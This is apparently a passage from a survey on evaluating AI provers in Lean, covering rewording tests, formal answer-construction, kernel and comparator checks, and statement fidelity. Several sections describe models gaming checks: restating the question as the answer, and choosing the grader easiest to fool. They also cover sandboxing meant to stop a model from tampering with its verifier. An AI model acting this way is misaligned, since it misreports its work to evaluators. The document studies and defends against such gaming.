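Newer results are mixed. In *MathAdv*, Goedel-Prover-V2 had the highest Lean score at 21.9 percent, or about 70 problems. GPT-5.4 solved about 55, even counting its successes with and without Codex together. But in *Live Lean Triathlon*, where all models worked in the same harness, the specialised model Leanstral completed very few proofs, while the two general-purpose models completed most of them with help. Leanstral is smaller, so specialisation may not be the cause. But the theorems there often need hundreds of lines of Lean, and in proofs of that length planning probably matters more than fluency with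 tactics.

### Changing the words and keeping the logic

The cleanest experiments stay within Lean and change only how the statement is written. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote miniF2F problems by reordering terms, changing notation or doing a little algebra. In the example theorem, this could mean replacing n(n+1) with n² + n. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved some theorems in nearly every attempt before such a change and almost never after it.

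They define two statements as equivalent if Lean tactics can turn each into the other. A proof of one then needs only a few extra lines to prove the other, so a large gap in scores between them is very unlikely to come from missing mathematical knowledge. General unfamiliarity with Lean can't explain the gap either, since both versions are written in it. The remaining explanation is that the model has learned to respond to particular wordings, either because it saw the original problem in training or because it saw many others written the same way.

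An evaluator can partly cancel this effect by dividing the attempts among several rewritten versions of the problem. Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.01 per attempt on the original wording and 0.3 on a rewritten one. If attempts are independent, 32 attempts at the original give a 28 percent chance of at least one proof, while 16 attempts at each version give more than 99 percent. Olejniczak and colleagues report that this method raised the overall success rate without using more attempts.

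Rewording problems by hand allows bigger changes but makes it harder to guarantee that the versions are equivalent. For 30 of the *MathAdv* problems, experts wrote a version that looks different but relies on the same reasoning. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals but failed their reworded versions, and it never solved a reworded version after failing the original. If wording made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 3 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4 the split was two to one, which is not evidence of a difference. Rewording can also require extra reasoning. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The reworded version is to prove that the smallest convex set containing the points is that triangle, which also requires an argument about convex sets.

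Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested whether models rely on memory of familiar names. The test used the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced progressively more characters in names such as `add` and `succ` with random ones, until the names were unrecognisable. The prompt contained all the renamed definitions and earlier theorems, so a model had everything it needed for the proof. Lean's kernel accepts the same proofs whatever the names are. Five models each attempted 68 theorems five times at each of six levels of renaming.

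All five models took longer with the altered names. Li reports that accuracy fell for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), and both changes were significant. The changes for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were not significant, and Li concludes that these models maintained their accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, at least for GPT-5 (p = 0.086), because a test on 68 theorems can easily miss a small drop. Renaming also leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could still recognise it as arithmetic, although Li saw no response that did so openly.

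The definitions in a problem can change as well as the names. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 exercises from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many mathematical objects from scratch instead of using Mathlib's, and translated each one into Mathlib's definitions. Human reviewers corrected 33 of the translations. Across five tests of specialised provers, each with 128 attempts per exercise, scores averaged 63 percent on the Mathlib versions and 38 percent on Tao's.

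The gap depended on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise needed. When an exercise needed none, the provers averaged 68 percent on the Mathlib version and 67 percent on Tao's. When it needed ten or more, they averaged 53 percent and 6 percent. The change of definitions also reversed the ranking of two models. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 109 of the Mathlib versions, and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model with only 8 attempts per exercise, solved 97. On Tao's versions, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 74 and GPT-5.1 solved 78.

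Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to models' difficulty in using unfamiliar definitions. That must be part of the cause, but Tao's versions can also require more proving. In an exercise on backwards induction, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Mathlib includes the basic facts about addition and order, whereas in Tao's version the model had to prove them again. A fairer comparison would add those facts, stated in Tao's definitions, to the prompt. Any remaining gap would be much stronger evidence that the provers depend on Mathlib's way of writing mathematics.

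## What makes an evaluation framework independent of format?

An evaluation framework's rules can give a proof the same credit however the evaluator worded the theorem and whatever language the model answered in. The framework can't prevent differences in performance that come from the models themselves, such as specialised provers solving far fewer exercises with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's.

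### Three kinds of independence

An evaluation is independent of problem type if the evaluator can pose any kind of mathematical problem under the same rules. Comparing responses with one stored answer doesn't allow this. It can't grade "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", which has no number to find, and it would reject correct answers to "find a number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 that is not prime", which has several known solutions.

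An evaluation framework is independent of response form if the model may reply in English, in Lean or with a counterexample. It is independent of the grader if the scoring rule uses only the verdict, whether that verdict came from Lean's kernel, a mathematician or a language model.

A benchmark can have some of these properties without the others. FormalProofBench can pose any theorem that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions, but it accepts only Lean code. A final-answer benchmark allows any form of reasoning but can't pose theorems that have no final answer.

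Independence from the grader is the hardest kind to achieve because graders make mistakes at different rates. The evaluator has to measure each grader's error rates and correct for them before treating their verdicts alike.

### Claim, submission and verdict

All this is easier if every task uses a common interface. The interface starts with a claim to settle, including all its hypotheses. A question becomes a claim with a blank, such as "the positive integers n for which n(n+45) is a perfect square are exactly ___".

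The model submits a position (that the claim is true, that it is false, or a value for the blank) with support in any form. The grader returns a verdict with its evidence. The verdict is "accepted" if the support establishes the position, "refuted" if the grader can point to a specific defect, and "unresolved" otherwise. The verdict applies only to the submission, so refuting a proof does not show that the theorem is false.

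Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, used something close to this interface on 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. GPT models could return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved", and unresolved conjectures went to a stronger model, for up to three passes. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the model that produced each result then reviewed it, and 84 percent passed. No expert checked the results, so this is weak evidence that they are correct. Still, a submission should be able to either prove or refute a conjecture, because a test that asked only for proofs would have excluded more than half of these results.

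The theorem that n(n+1) is never a perfect square for positive n can go through the interface in four forms:

| Submission | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The number 0, as the count of positive n that give a square | Unresolved | The number is right, but nothing supports it |
| The two-line proof in English | Accepted | The grader confirms both inequalities and that no square lies between n² and (n+1)² |
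| The Lean proof | Accepted | The kernel accepts the code, and a reader confirms that its statement matches the theorem |
| "n = 0 is a counterexample" | Refuted | 0 is not positive |

An evaluator can still record that the bare number was correct, but as a separate result.

Small changes to the other submissions would change their verdicts. If the English proof argued only that n and n+1 cannot both be squares, the grader could refute it with 2 × 8 = 16, a witness that anyone can check without reading the rest. If the Lean proof misspelled the name of a lemma, the verdict should be "unresolved", because the error message reveals no mistake in the mathematics. Neither submission would earn credit, but keeping the two verdicts separate still helps, because many unresolved Lean submissions suggest that syntax may be hiding some of the model's ability.

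The verdict on the counterexample depends on the word "positive". Barbeau's wording omits it, and n = 0 refutes that version. Jenne and colleagues saw many submissions like this. One model offered a graph with a single vertex as a "literal counterexample", and another counterexample was the trivial group. They suspect that in at least some of these cases, whoever posed the conjecture had meant to exclude the example. A grader has to accept such a submission because the claim as posed is false, but its evidence should include the missing hypothesis so that someone can repair the claim.

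*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses this kind of repair process. The project, led by Google DeepMind, has collected 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. People inspect any proof of an open conjecture, and if it works only because the statement is faulty, the maintainers correct the statement in the next version of the benchmark.

### The invariance test

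An evaluator can test a framework by giving it two equivalent versions of a theorem, with submissions that have the same mathematical content, and checking that the verdicts match. If a grader accepts the two-line proof for n(n+1) but rejects the same proof for n² + n, the framework is sensitive to wording. Olejniczak and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues instead reworded problems and had models write new proofs. That tests the model's sensitivity to wording, such as whether a model that can prove the theorem about n(n+1) fails when it reads n² + n.

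An LLM grader can also give different verdicts on the same proof. If it accepts a proof 90 percent of the time, two independent gradings will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to grade each version of the proof repeatedly and check whether the acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain.

In Lean, the test can be partly automated. Given a Lean proof that two statements are equivalent, a program can turn any proof of one into a proof of the other. *Sage* (2026) tried to establish such equivalences for 91 Olympiad problems, each with one Lean statement written by people and another by an AI system. A language model, helped by Lean's error messages, proved 70 of the pairs equivalent. For 11 others, nobody could determine whether the statements were equivalent. In one of these, a problem from 1983, one statement was about points in a plane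 and the other about inequalities between side lengths.

Logical equivalence is also too weak on its own. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A language model could prove two Olympiad statements equivalent by solving both problems separately, which would not show that they mean the same thing. Olejniczak and colleagues avoided this by allowing only the equivalences that simple Lean tactics can establish.

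"The same mathematical content" is hardest to define when one proof is in English and the other in Lean. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) describe a system in which GPT-5 writes an English proof and then translates it into Lean. A person checks only that the hypotheses and conclusion match. If Lean accepts the code, the theorem is proved, but as Le Duc and Liberti point out, the English proof could still be wrong. GPT-5 may have repaired a gap or used a different argument when translating. The two proofs are therefore separate submissions, and a verdict on one doesn't apply to the other.

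### Translating everything into a proof assistant

An evaluator could require every problem and response to be in Lean, so that Lean's kernel grades the responses. Questions with unknown answers are awkward to write in Lean, because a theorem normally includes its answer. In *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted 33 entries on PutnamBench's Lean leaderboard that gave the model the answer and only 2 that did not.

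Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Theorem Proving*, designed Formal Problem-Solving (FPS) to bring such questions inside the proof assistant. They define a problem by four things: the given variables, an unknown, the hypotheses, and the conditions that the unknown must satisfy. To solve the problem, a model has to prove that a suitable unknown exists. The question about n(n+45) has no given variables or hypotheses, and it becomes:

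```lean
∃ a : Set ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ,
  n ∈ a ↔ 0 < n ∧ ∃ t : ℕ, t * t = n * (n + 45)
```

FPS splits this into a hole for the set `a` and a goal of proving the condition for whatever fills the hole. The model uses ordinary Lean tactics to fill the hole, say with {3, 4, 15, 36, 80, 147, 484}, and then has to prove that these numbers and no others satisfy the condition. When no holes or goals remain, FPS reads the answer from Lean. Liu and colleagues prove that FPS is sound, meaning that any answer it produces satisfies the formal conditions.

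The same scheme covers calculations, counterexamples and yes-or-no questions, where the unknown is "true" or "false". It can also express a physics problem about a droplet falling through mist, with the equations of motion as hypotheses. But someone has to translate each problem correctly. One published yes-or-no example asks about the powers of a real number α. Its Lean version lets α be any function from natural numbers to integers, which makes the question trivial.

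Soundness doesn't prevent a model from filling the hole with the question itself, as in Hard Mode. FPS therefore also compares the answer with a stored one using Restricted Propositional Equivalence, which requires Lean to prove the two equal with a short list of automatic tactics. These tactics can simplify an expression but are usually too weak to solve the problem. On 300 responses that people had already marked, the method accepted no wrong answers and rejected about 3 percent of the correct ones.

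FPS needs an answer key, which limits the types of problem it can grade. One of the examples asks for an n that makes 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 composite, and the stored answer is 5. A model that answered 6 and proved it would also be right, but FPS would reject the answer because it doesn't match the key. For problems with several acceptable answers, a grader should check the proof and find some other way to rule out answers that only restate the problem.

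A variant called Deductive FPS makes the model derive its answer. The model first assumes that n(n+45) is a square and works forward to a conclusion, such as "n is 3, 4, 15, 36, 80, 147 or 484". This shows that the list leaves out no solutions. The model can then work backward to show that every number on the list is a solution. Without this second step, a list with extra numbers could pass Lean's check.

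The table shows one model's results under each version, as percentages of the problems in three benchmarks adapted from existing ones. "Answer not matched" means that Lean accepted the proof but could not show that the answer equalled the stored one.

| | FormalMath500 (387 problems) | MiniF2F-Solving (375) | PutnamBench-Solving (324) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FPS, InternLM2.5-StepProver** | | | |
| Solved | 23.8 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
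| Answer not matched | 19.4 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Proved when given the answer | 47.5 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| **Deductive FPS, DeepSeek-V3** | | | |
| Solved | 15.5 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Answer not matched | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The PutnamBench results are still useful, although the models are long out of date. InternLM2.5-StepProver produced accepted proofs for 91 problems, but none of its answers matched the stored ones. When it was given the correct answers, it proved only 5 problems. Most of the 91 answers probably just restated the problem. Deductive FPS almost eliminated unmatched answers, but this may be partly because it used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that saw ten worked examples, while InternLM2.5-StepProver had been trained to prove theorems.

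Newer models take the same shortcut. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four attempts at each of 346 PutnamBench questions. Lean accepted its proofs for 142 of them, but only 8 of those had a genuine answer. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues list the symbols that an answer may contain. For n(n+45), the list could allow numerals and explicit sets but no quantifiers, so the restated question would fail. Grading doesn't require the stored answer, but somebody still has to choose a suitable list for each problem. The automatic rules for choosing lists excluded the true answer in 13 percent of the PutnamBench questions, and Sun and colleagues fixed those by hand.

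Other remedies narrow the range of answers. The prover in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a list of candidate answers and may propose a new one only if all the candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, requires an explicit definition that computes the solution.

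Translation also takes money and time, and it leaves out some mathematics. Sun and colleagues spent about $475 to solve 17 of the 346 questions, using GPT-5.4 to find the answers and Goedel-Prover-V2 to prove them. More than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are in number theory and combinatorics, partly because Mathlib lacks the definitions for many other subjects. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, note that formalizing research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with AI help. Formalization took Le Duc and Liberti so much longer than expected that they added a notice telling readers not to treat any of their results as correct yet.

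### Answers, prose and rival models

Grading takes much less work when every theorem is reduced to a final answer. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this for inequalities in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, asking for either the largest constant that keeps an inequality true or the right sign to put between its two sides. A program or a simple LLM check can mark both kinds of answer, but a model can guess the sign from six options.

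Sheng and colleagues tried to avoid grading proofs, but to find out whether the reasoning was sound, they had to grade them with four LLM judges that looked for faults such as logical gaps and generalizing from a few cases. Accuracy then fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 got only 8 percent of the problems fully right. The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge that checked calculations agreed with human labels only 71 percent of the time.

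An evaluator can instead grade everything in natural language. This allows any theorem that mathematicians can write down and any argument they would recognize, and a Lean proof can come with an English explanation. But graders are fallible. Expert mathematicians are also slow and expensive, and LLM graders can miss errors or object to valid steps. Barkallah and colleagues try to bring some of Lean's rigor to natural-language proofs. A language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. In their tests this found errors more reliably than grading the whole proof at once, but the model may change the argument when rewriting it.

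The remaining strategy is to let rival models attack every submission. A critic has to produce a specific defect, which a much weaker grader may be able to check, as with 2 × 8 = 16. The method needs no answer key and suits any subject in which critics can state their objections clearly. But a proof that survives may only have met weak critics, so survival is not the same as acceptance. The work also grows quickly with the number of models. If ten models each attack the other nine's proofs of a single theorem, they produce 90 attacks, and someone has to judge the ones that claim an error.

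None of these strategies provides all three kinds of independence. The best compromise is probably to combine them. The model would choose the form of its submission, and the framework would use the most reliable checker available for that form and record which checker gave the verdict. The kernel would check Lean code, a program would check a proposed counterexample where possible, and expert or LLM graders would check an English proof, with rivals looking for errors the graders missed.

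### Can any evaluation be free of format?

The combined approach still has a format, because every prompt and every grader favours some style of work, and the effects can be large. In *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6 percent of 100 statements in a single response and 68 percent when it could use Lean tools. Instructions can also change how models approach a problem. Jenne and colleagues at first asked for citations and allowed web searches, and the models ran a median of 18 searches per conjecture. The responses seemed to concentrate on reviewing the literature instead of solving the problem, so the later passes had no web access.

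The objection rules out a score that measures only mathematical ability, but it affects failures more than successes. A valid proof establishes the theorem whatever its format, while a failure shows only that the model did not prove the theorem with that wording, those tools and that number of attempts. A framework can therefore report proofs without qualification, as far as its graders are reliable, but it has to report failures together with their format.

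An evaluator can also measure how much a framework's verdicts depend on format by running the invariance test on a sample of theorems. The evaluator then publishes how often the verdict changes. If rewording changes 2 percent of the verdicts, the framework still depends on format, but it can support a comparison between models whose scores differ by 20 points.

Letting models choose their format can reward a model for choosing the one whose grader is easiest to fool, since a model that often writes invalid proofs will score best there. Evaluators comparing models should also test them all in the same set of formats and publish the score for each format before combining the scores.

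## What has been shown when a proof assistant accepts a proof?

Lean's kernel is the most reliable grader available to a format-independent framework, but it checks only the code it receives. The evaluator also has to confirm that this code proves the theorem in the task and assumes nothing extra, and that nothing interfered with the check.

### From Lean file to verdict

To check the proof that n(n+1) is not a perfect square for positive n, Lean first elaborates the file, which means turning its text into fully explicit expressions. It determines that `n * (n + 1)` is a product of natural numbers, finds the lemma `Nat.not_exists_sq` in Mathlib, and runs the two `nlinarith` commands. If a lemma does not exist or a tactic fails, Lean reports an error. Otherwise the result is one large expression, and the kernel checks that its type is the theorem's statement.

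The evaluator then runs Lean's command `#print axioms` to list the axioms that the proof depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Any other axiom needs an explanation. Lean turns every `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which appears on the list even when the placeholder is in an earlier lemma that the theorem only cites.

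Finally, the evaluator compares the proved statement with the one in the task. If a model changed `0 < n` to `1 < n` and proved the result, Lean would accept the proof even though it was for the wrong theorem. The comparison has to include every definition the statement uses, because changing the definition of "perfect square" would change the theorem even if the statement's wording stayed the same.

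"It compiles" is therefore not enough, since a file that contains a `sorry` or proves some other theorem compiles too.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. That is a sensible precaution even if the model has no intention to deceive, since training may have rewarded it for passing a check by any means. The manual describes four levels of checking:

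| Check | What it adds | What the evaluator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean builds the file without errors or warnings | The theorem has a complete proof that the kernel accepted | Everything the file imports |
| List of axioms | No placeholders or extra axioms anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The honesty of the imported libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | A second pass of the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that Lean recorded without a proper check | That no code in the project has compromised the computer or changed what the statement means |
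| comparator | A build in isolation, and a comparison with the evaluator's own copy of the statement | The kernel, comparator itself, the isolation, and the evaluator's statement |

### Defences in OEIS Open

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) builds checks of this strength into a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Because the models can run any command in their working environment, each attempt passes through three containers, which are isolated software environments, without network access. The model works in the first container, and only the text of its Lean file is passed on. The second container compiles that text with a clean copy of Lean. The third compiles the evaluator's own copy of the conjecture and compares the two results. The model therefore can't affect the verdict by changing its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, and any code that runs during compilation is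 isolated from the final check.

SafeVerify makes the comparison. According to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, it first replays both files through the kernel. It then requires every theorem and definition in the evaluator's file to appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The contents of definitions must also match, except where the evaluator left a placeholder to fill. The submission may depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

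Comparator, which Lean's developers maintain, does a similar job. It builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, and makes its comparison outside the sandbox. Reservoir's *Comparator* page states that, if the tool's assumptions hold, an accepted submission proves the same statement as the evaluator's file, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. It also states that, for tasks with a blank to fill, someone must check that the answer doesn't just restate the question.

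The two checkers sometimes disagree. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's submissions for 147 conjectures. Adamczewski then rechecked all the model's submissions with comparator, which did not confirm five of the 147, all for conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. This brought the total to 144, a difference that matters only if two models are nearly tied.

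Benchmarks also differ in what they permit. In the proof about n(n+45), for example, the model can check every n up to 484 by calculation. The kernel can do the calculation, or the tactic `native_decide` can compile it into a program and run that. Using `native_decide` is faster, but the evaluator then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. SafeVerify rejects proofs that use it. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), the current version of FormalProofBench, accepts them. Vals AI used to reject them, but reversed its decision because its instructions to the models had not ruled them out. The reversal affected seven models, each on a single problem.

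### Errors in the kernel

All these checks rely on the kernel, a program that can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two within a week, either of which could have led the kernel to accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it did not affect comparator. Ramana Kumar found the second, which did affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Triggering either bug required deliberately constructed code, so an ordinary proof attempt would be very unlikely to do it.

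The main defence is a second kernel written by different programmers. Comparator can run one called nanoda, and a proof then has to pass both kernels. Nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar found. Two kernels can still share a mistake, and another Lean release note describes a false proof that both accepted. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) instead proves that parts of a Lean kernel are correct. This work has already exposed one bug.

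The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 proof checkers, some of them variants of each other, on proofs already known to be valid or invalid. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. People chose the tests to cover the kinds of error they could think of, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about other kinds. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to add a simple command that rechecks a project with several kernels.

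### What acceptance guarantees

If Lean's logic is sound and the kernel, the checker and the sandbox all work, then a proof that passes every check shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions and the permitted axioms. No step is missing, however long the proof is. This holds even if nobody understands the argument, as could happen with a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, whether the proof is clear or interesting, and whether the model derived the proof or reproduced it from its training data.

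### Running a formal benchmark

FormalProofBench shows how much a score depends on the test conditions. Ravi and colleagues allowed up to six tool calls, such as a Mathlib search or a run of Lean code, in each of the 40 turns. A model scored zero on any problem where it did not submit a proof. All the models used the same versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a proof that works in one version can fail in another. The prompt also forbade the word `sorry` even in comments, where it would not affect the proof. Checking which axioms a proof uses is more precise than searching for forbidden words, and Vals AI now inspects the axioms of every accepted submission.

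Claude Opus 4.5, the top scorer, took an average of 67 minutes and $1.34 per problem. GPT-5 Nano solved more than a third as many problems at 5 cents each.

Ravi and colleagues found that models that ran code more often tended to solve more problems, which they attribute to the feedback from Lean. Weaker models often spent their turns searching Mathlib for lemmas that did not exist. Ravi and colleagues call the correlation strong in their conclusion but modest in the caption of their graph, and the graph shows a modest one. GPT-5 ran very little code and came fourth, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot and solved only 4 percent of the problems.

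Results from newer models weaken the finding further. Vals AI reports that the balance between searching and running code no longer predicts a model's score, and that two strong models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, make far fewer tool calls than most. Lean's feedback probably still helps, but a stronger model needs less of it to finish a proof. Limiting the number of code runs for a single model would be a better test than comparing different models.

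The current ProofBench has 100 private problems, and by 29 October 2026 four systems had solved all of them. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem. Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, but graduate problems of this kind no longer separate the best systems.

### What a rejection can hide

A model can score low on ProofBench for reasons that have little to do with its mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 16 percent, although nearly every proof it submitted was correct. On most problems it used up its 40 turns without submitting anything, despite repeated warnings and a last turn in which it could only submit.

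Other models find a correct strategy but fail to write a proof that Lean accepts. One of Ravi and colleagues' examples, from algebraic geometry, asks for a proof that a property of a geometric object is the same relative to either of two base objects. Claude Opus 4.5 found the correct strategy, but Lean could not automatically infer that one of the maps had the required property. GPT-5.2 included that step explicitly, and Lean accepted its proof. In an example from measure theory, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used the same argument, but Gemini applied lemmas about real numbers where Lean required nonnegative ones. A mathematician might have given either failed attempt most of the marks.

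Partial progress also earns no credit. A file that proves both inequalities for n(n+1) but leaves `sorry` in the last line scores zero, just as an empty file does. Counting the remaining placeholders would not be a fair way to give partial credit, because a model can leave the whole difficulty in one of them. Adamczewski points out that if a model proved that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might accept that as the final result on the conjecture, but OEIS Open would give no credit.

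One ProofBench problem shows the effects of both budget and library. The task is to prove that when a hypersurface cuts an affine variety (a shape defined by polynomial equations) without containing it, every piece of the intersection has exactly one dimension less than the variety. AlephProver, a specialised system from the company Logical Intelligence, failed four times with a limit of $75. After Vals AI raised the limit to $500, AlephProver succeeded at a cost of $113. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, first had to write about 450 lines of supporting theory, most of which a mathematician writing the proof on paper could cite from a textbook.

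### Research-level projects

Missing groundwork is a larger problem in research, where a project often has to build its own definitions and lemmas. Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), in *RLMEval*, tested models on 613 theorems from six Lean projects, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem. Each project has a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that links to the main Lean theorems, and the test used only those. Routine lemmas made up more than 70 percent of the theorems in five of the projects. Models could cite these lemmas in "easy" mode, but in "normal" mode they had to do without them or prove their own.

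DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did best, with these percentages after 128 attempts per theorem:

| | Normal mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Lean statement only | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Lean statement and English proof | 10.3 | 16.7 |

The routine lemmas raised the score by about six points, while the English proof raised it by two at most. The model apparently lacked formal groundwork more than it lacked a plan. But some of the English proofs were too terse to follow without knowing the rest of the project, so the table may understate the value of a good plan. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, complete English proofs helped Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, a good deal.

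Results also varied between projects. The highest success rate was 32.1 percent in a project on Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, where the human proofs of the main theorems averaged 9 lines. No model exceeded 2.7 percent in a project on Carleson's theorem in analysis, where those proofs averaged 27 lines. Poiroux and colleagues found that the models mostly succeeded on theorems with very short human proofs.

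These scores come from small 2025 models with about 7 billion parameters, and current systems would almost certainly do much better. Having two modes is still useful. If a model fails in normal mode but succeeds in easy mode, the evaluator learns that it could prove the main theorem once it had the supporting lemmas, which a single verdict would not show.

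## Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?

Comparator can confirm that a model proved the evaluator's formal statement, but a person or program has to write that statement first. Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal theorem. Many formal statements are now produced by autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. Lean often accepts these translations even when they don't match the original theorem.

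### Three wrong versions of one theorem

The correct Lean statement of the example assumes `0 < n` and concludes that no t satisfies `t * t = n * (n + 1)`. Small changes turn it into something else:

```lean
theorem no_hypothesis (n : ℕ) :
    ¬ ∃ t : ℕ, t * t = n * (n + 1) := by sorry

theorem impossible_hypothesis (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 0 < n) (h₂ : n < 1) :
    ¬ ∃ t : ℕ, t * t = n * (n + 1) := by sorry

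theorem wrong_product (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) :
    ¬ ∃ t : ℕ, t * t = n * n + 1 := by sorry
```

`no_hypothesis` is false at n = 0, so no model can prove it. An evaluator who used it would record a failure for every model.

`impossible_hypothesis` is vacuously true, because no natural number is both greater than 0 and less than 1. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple whole-number arithmetic, can derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, so a model would get full marks without proving anything about squares.

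`wrong_product` is missing a pair of brackets, so it is about n² + 1 instead of n² + n. It is also true for positive n, since n² + 1 lies strictly between n² and (n+1)², and almost the same Lean proof works. The kernel's verdict would be correct for all three statements, but the evaluator would learn nothing from it about the intended theorem.

Sometimes the informal statement has the error. Erdős problem 123 asks whether every large integer is a sum of certain products of powers of a, b and c, where a, b and c are integers of at least 1 with no common factors. If all three are 1, the only term is 1, and the answer is trivially no. A word-for-word translation would keep this defect, so Snyder, who built an AI system called Star Fleet Math, proved a Lean version that requires a, b and c to be greater than 1 and labelled it the intended statement.

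### Deriving each statement from the other

If people have already approved a Lean statement of a theorem, a program can compare a new translation with it. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, a check that runs short proof scripts to derive each statement from the other and passes only if both derivations succeed. To derive statement B from statement A, it first tries to prove B by citing A directly. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive A's hypotheses from B's. If that also fails, it proves A's conclusion as an intermediate fact and tries to finish from there. Like Olejniczak and colleagues' equivalence test, BEq+ uses only simple tactics, so that it is unlikely to prove B without using A.

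BEq+ should accept a version of the example with `n ≠ 0` in place of `0 < n`. It should reject `no_hypothesis`, because a theorem about positive n doesn't cover the case n = 0.

To test the BEq+ check, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 machine translations of undergraduate exercises that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. BEq+ accepted about 550 of the 1,142 faithful translations (48.3 percent) and about 11 of the 2,610 unfaithful ones. Of the translations it accepted, 98.0 percent were faithful. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but rejection is only weak evidence that it is unfaithful.

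BEq+ understates how well models translate. GPT-4o's best accuracy on a corrected version of the exercises was 45.1 percent by human judgement and 23.4 percent by BEq+. BEq+ is much better at ranking models and methods than at measuring their accuracy. Over 65 combinations of model and method, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.872 with the human one (1 would mean identical rankings). Ranking by the share of statements that type-check gave a correlation of 0.560.

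The check can also give the wrong result when the approved statement contains a mistake. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in the published Lean 4 versions of 118 of ProofNet's 371 exercises. Even a perfect equivalence test would have rejected correct translations of those exercises.

### Comparing structure

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ASSESS*, measure how similar two Lean statements are. Their program turns each one into a tree, with operators at the branching points and the things they act on below. In the tree for `n * (n + 1)`, multiplication has two branches, n and an addition, and the addition has branches n and 1. The distance d between two trees is the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or relabel to turn one into the other, and

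similarity = 1 − d / (number of nodes in the larger tree).

Since a + b and b + a have different trees, the program also searches for valid Lean rewrites that bring the two statements closer. It then counts a pair as equivalent if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method is poorly suited to catching a missing hypothesis. Deleting `0 < n` removes only a few nodes, so `no_hypothesis` stays very similar to the correct statement even though it is false.

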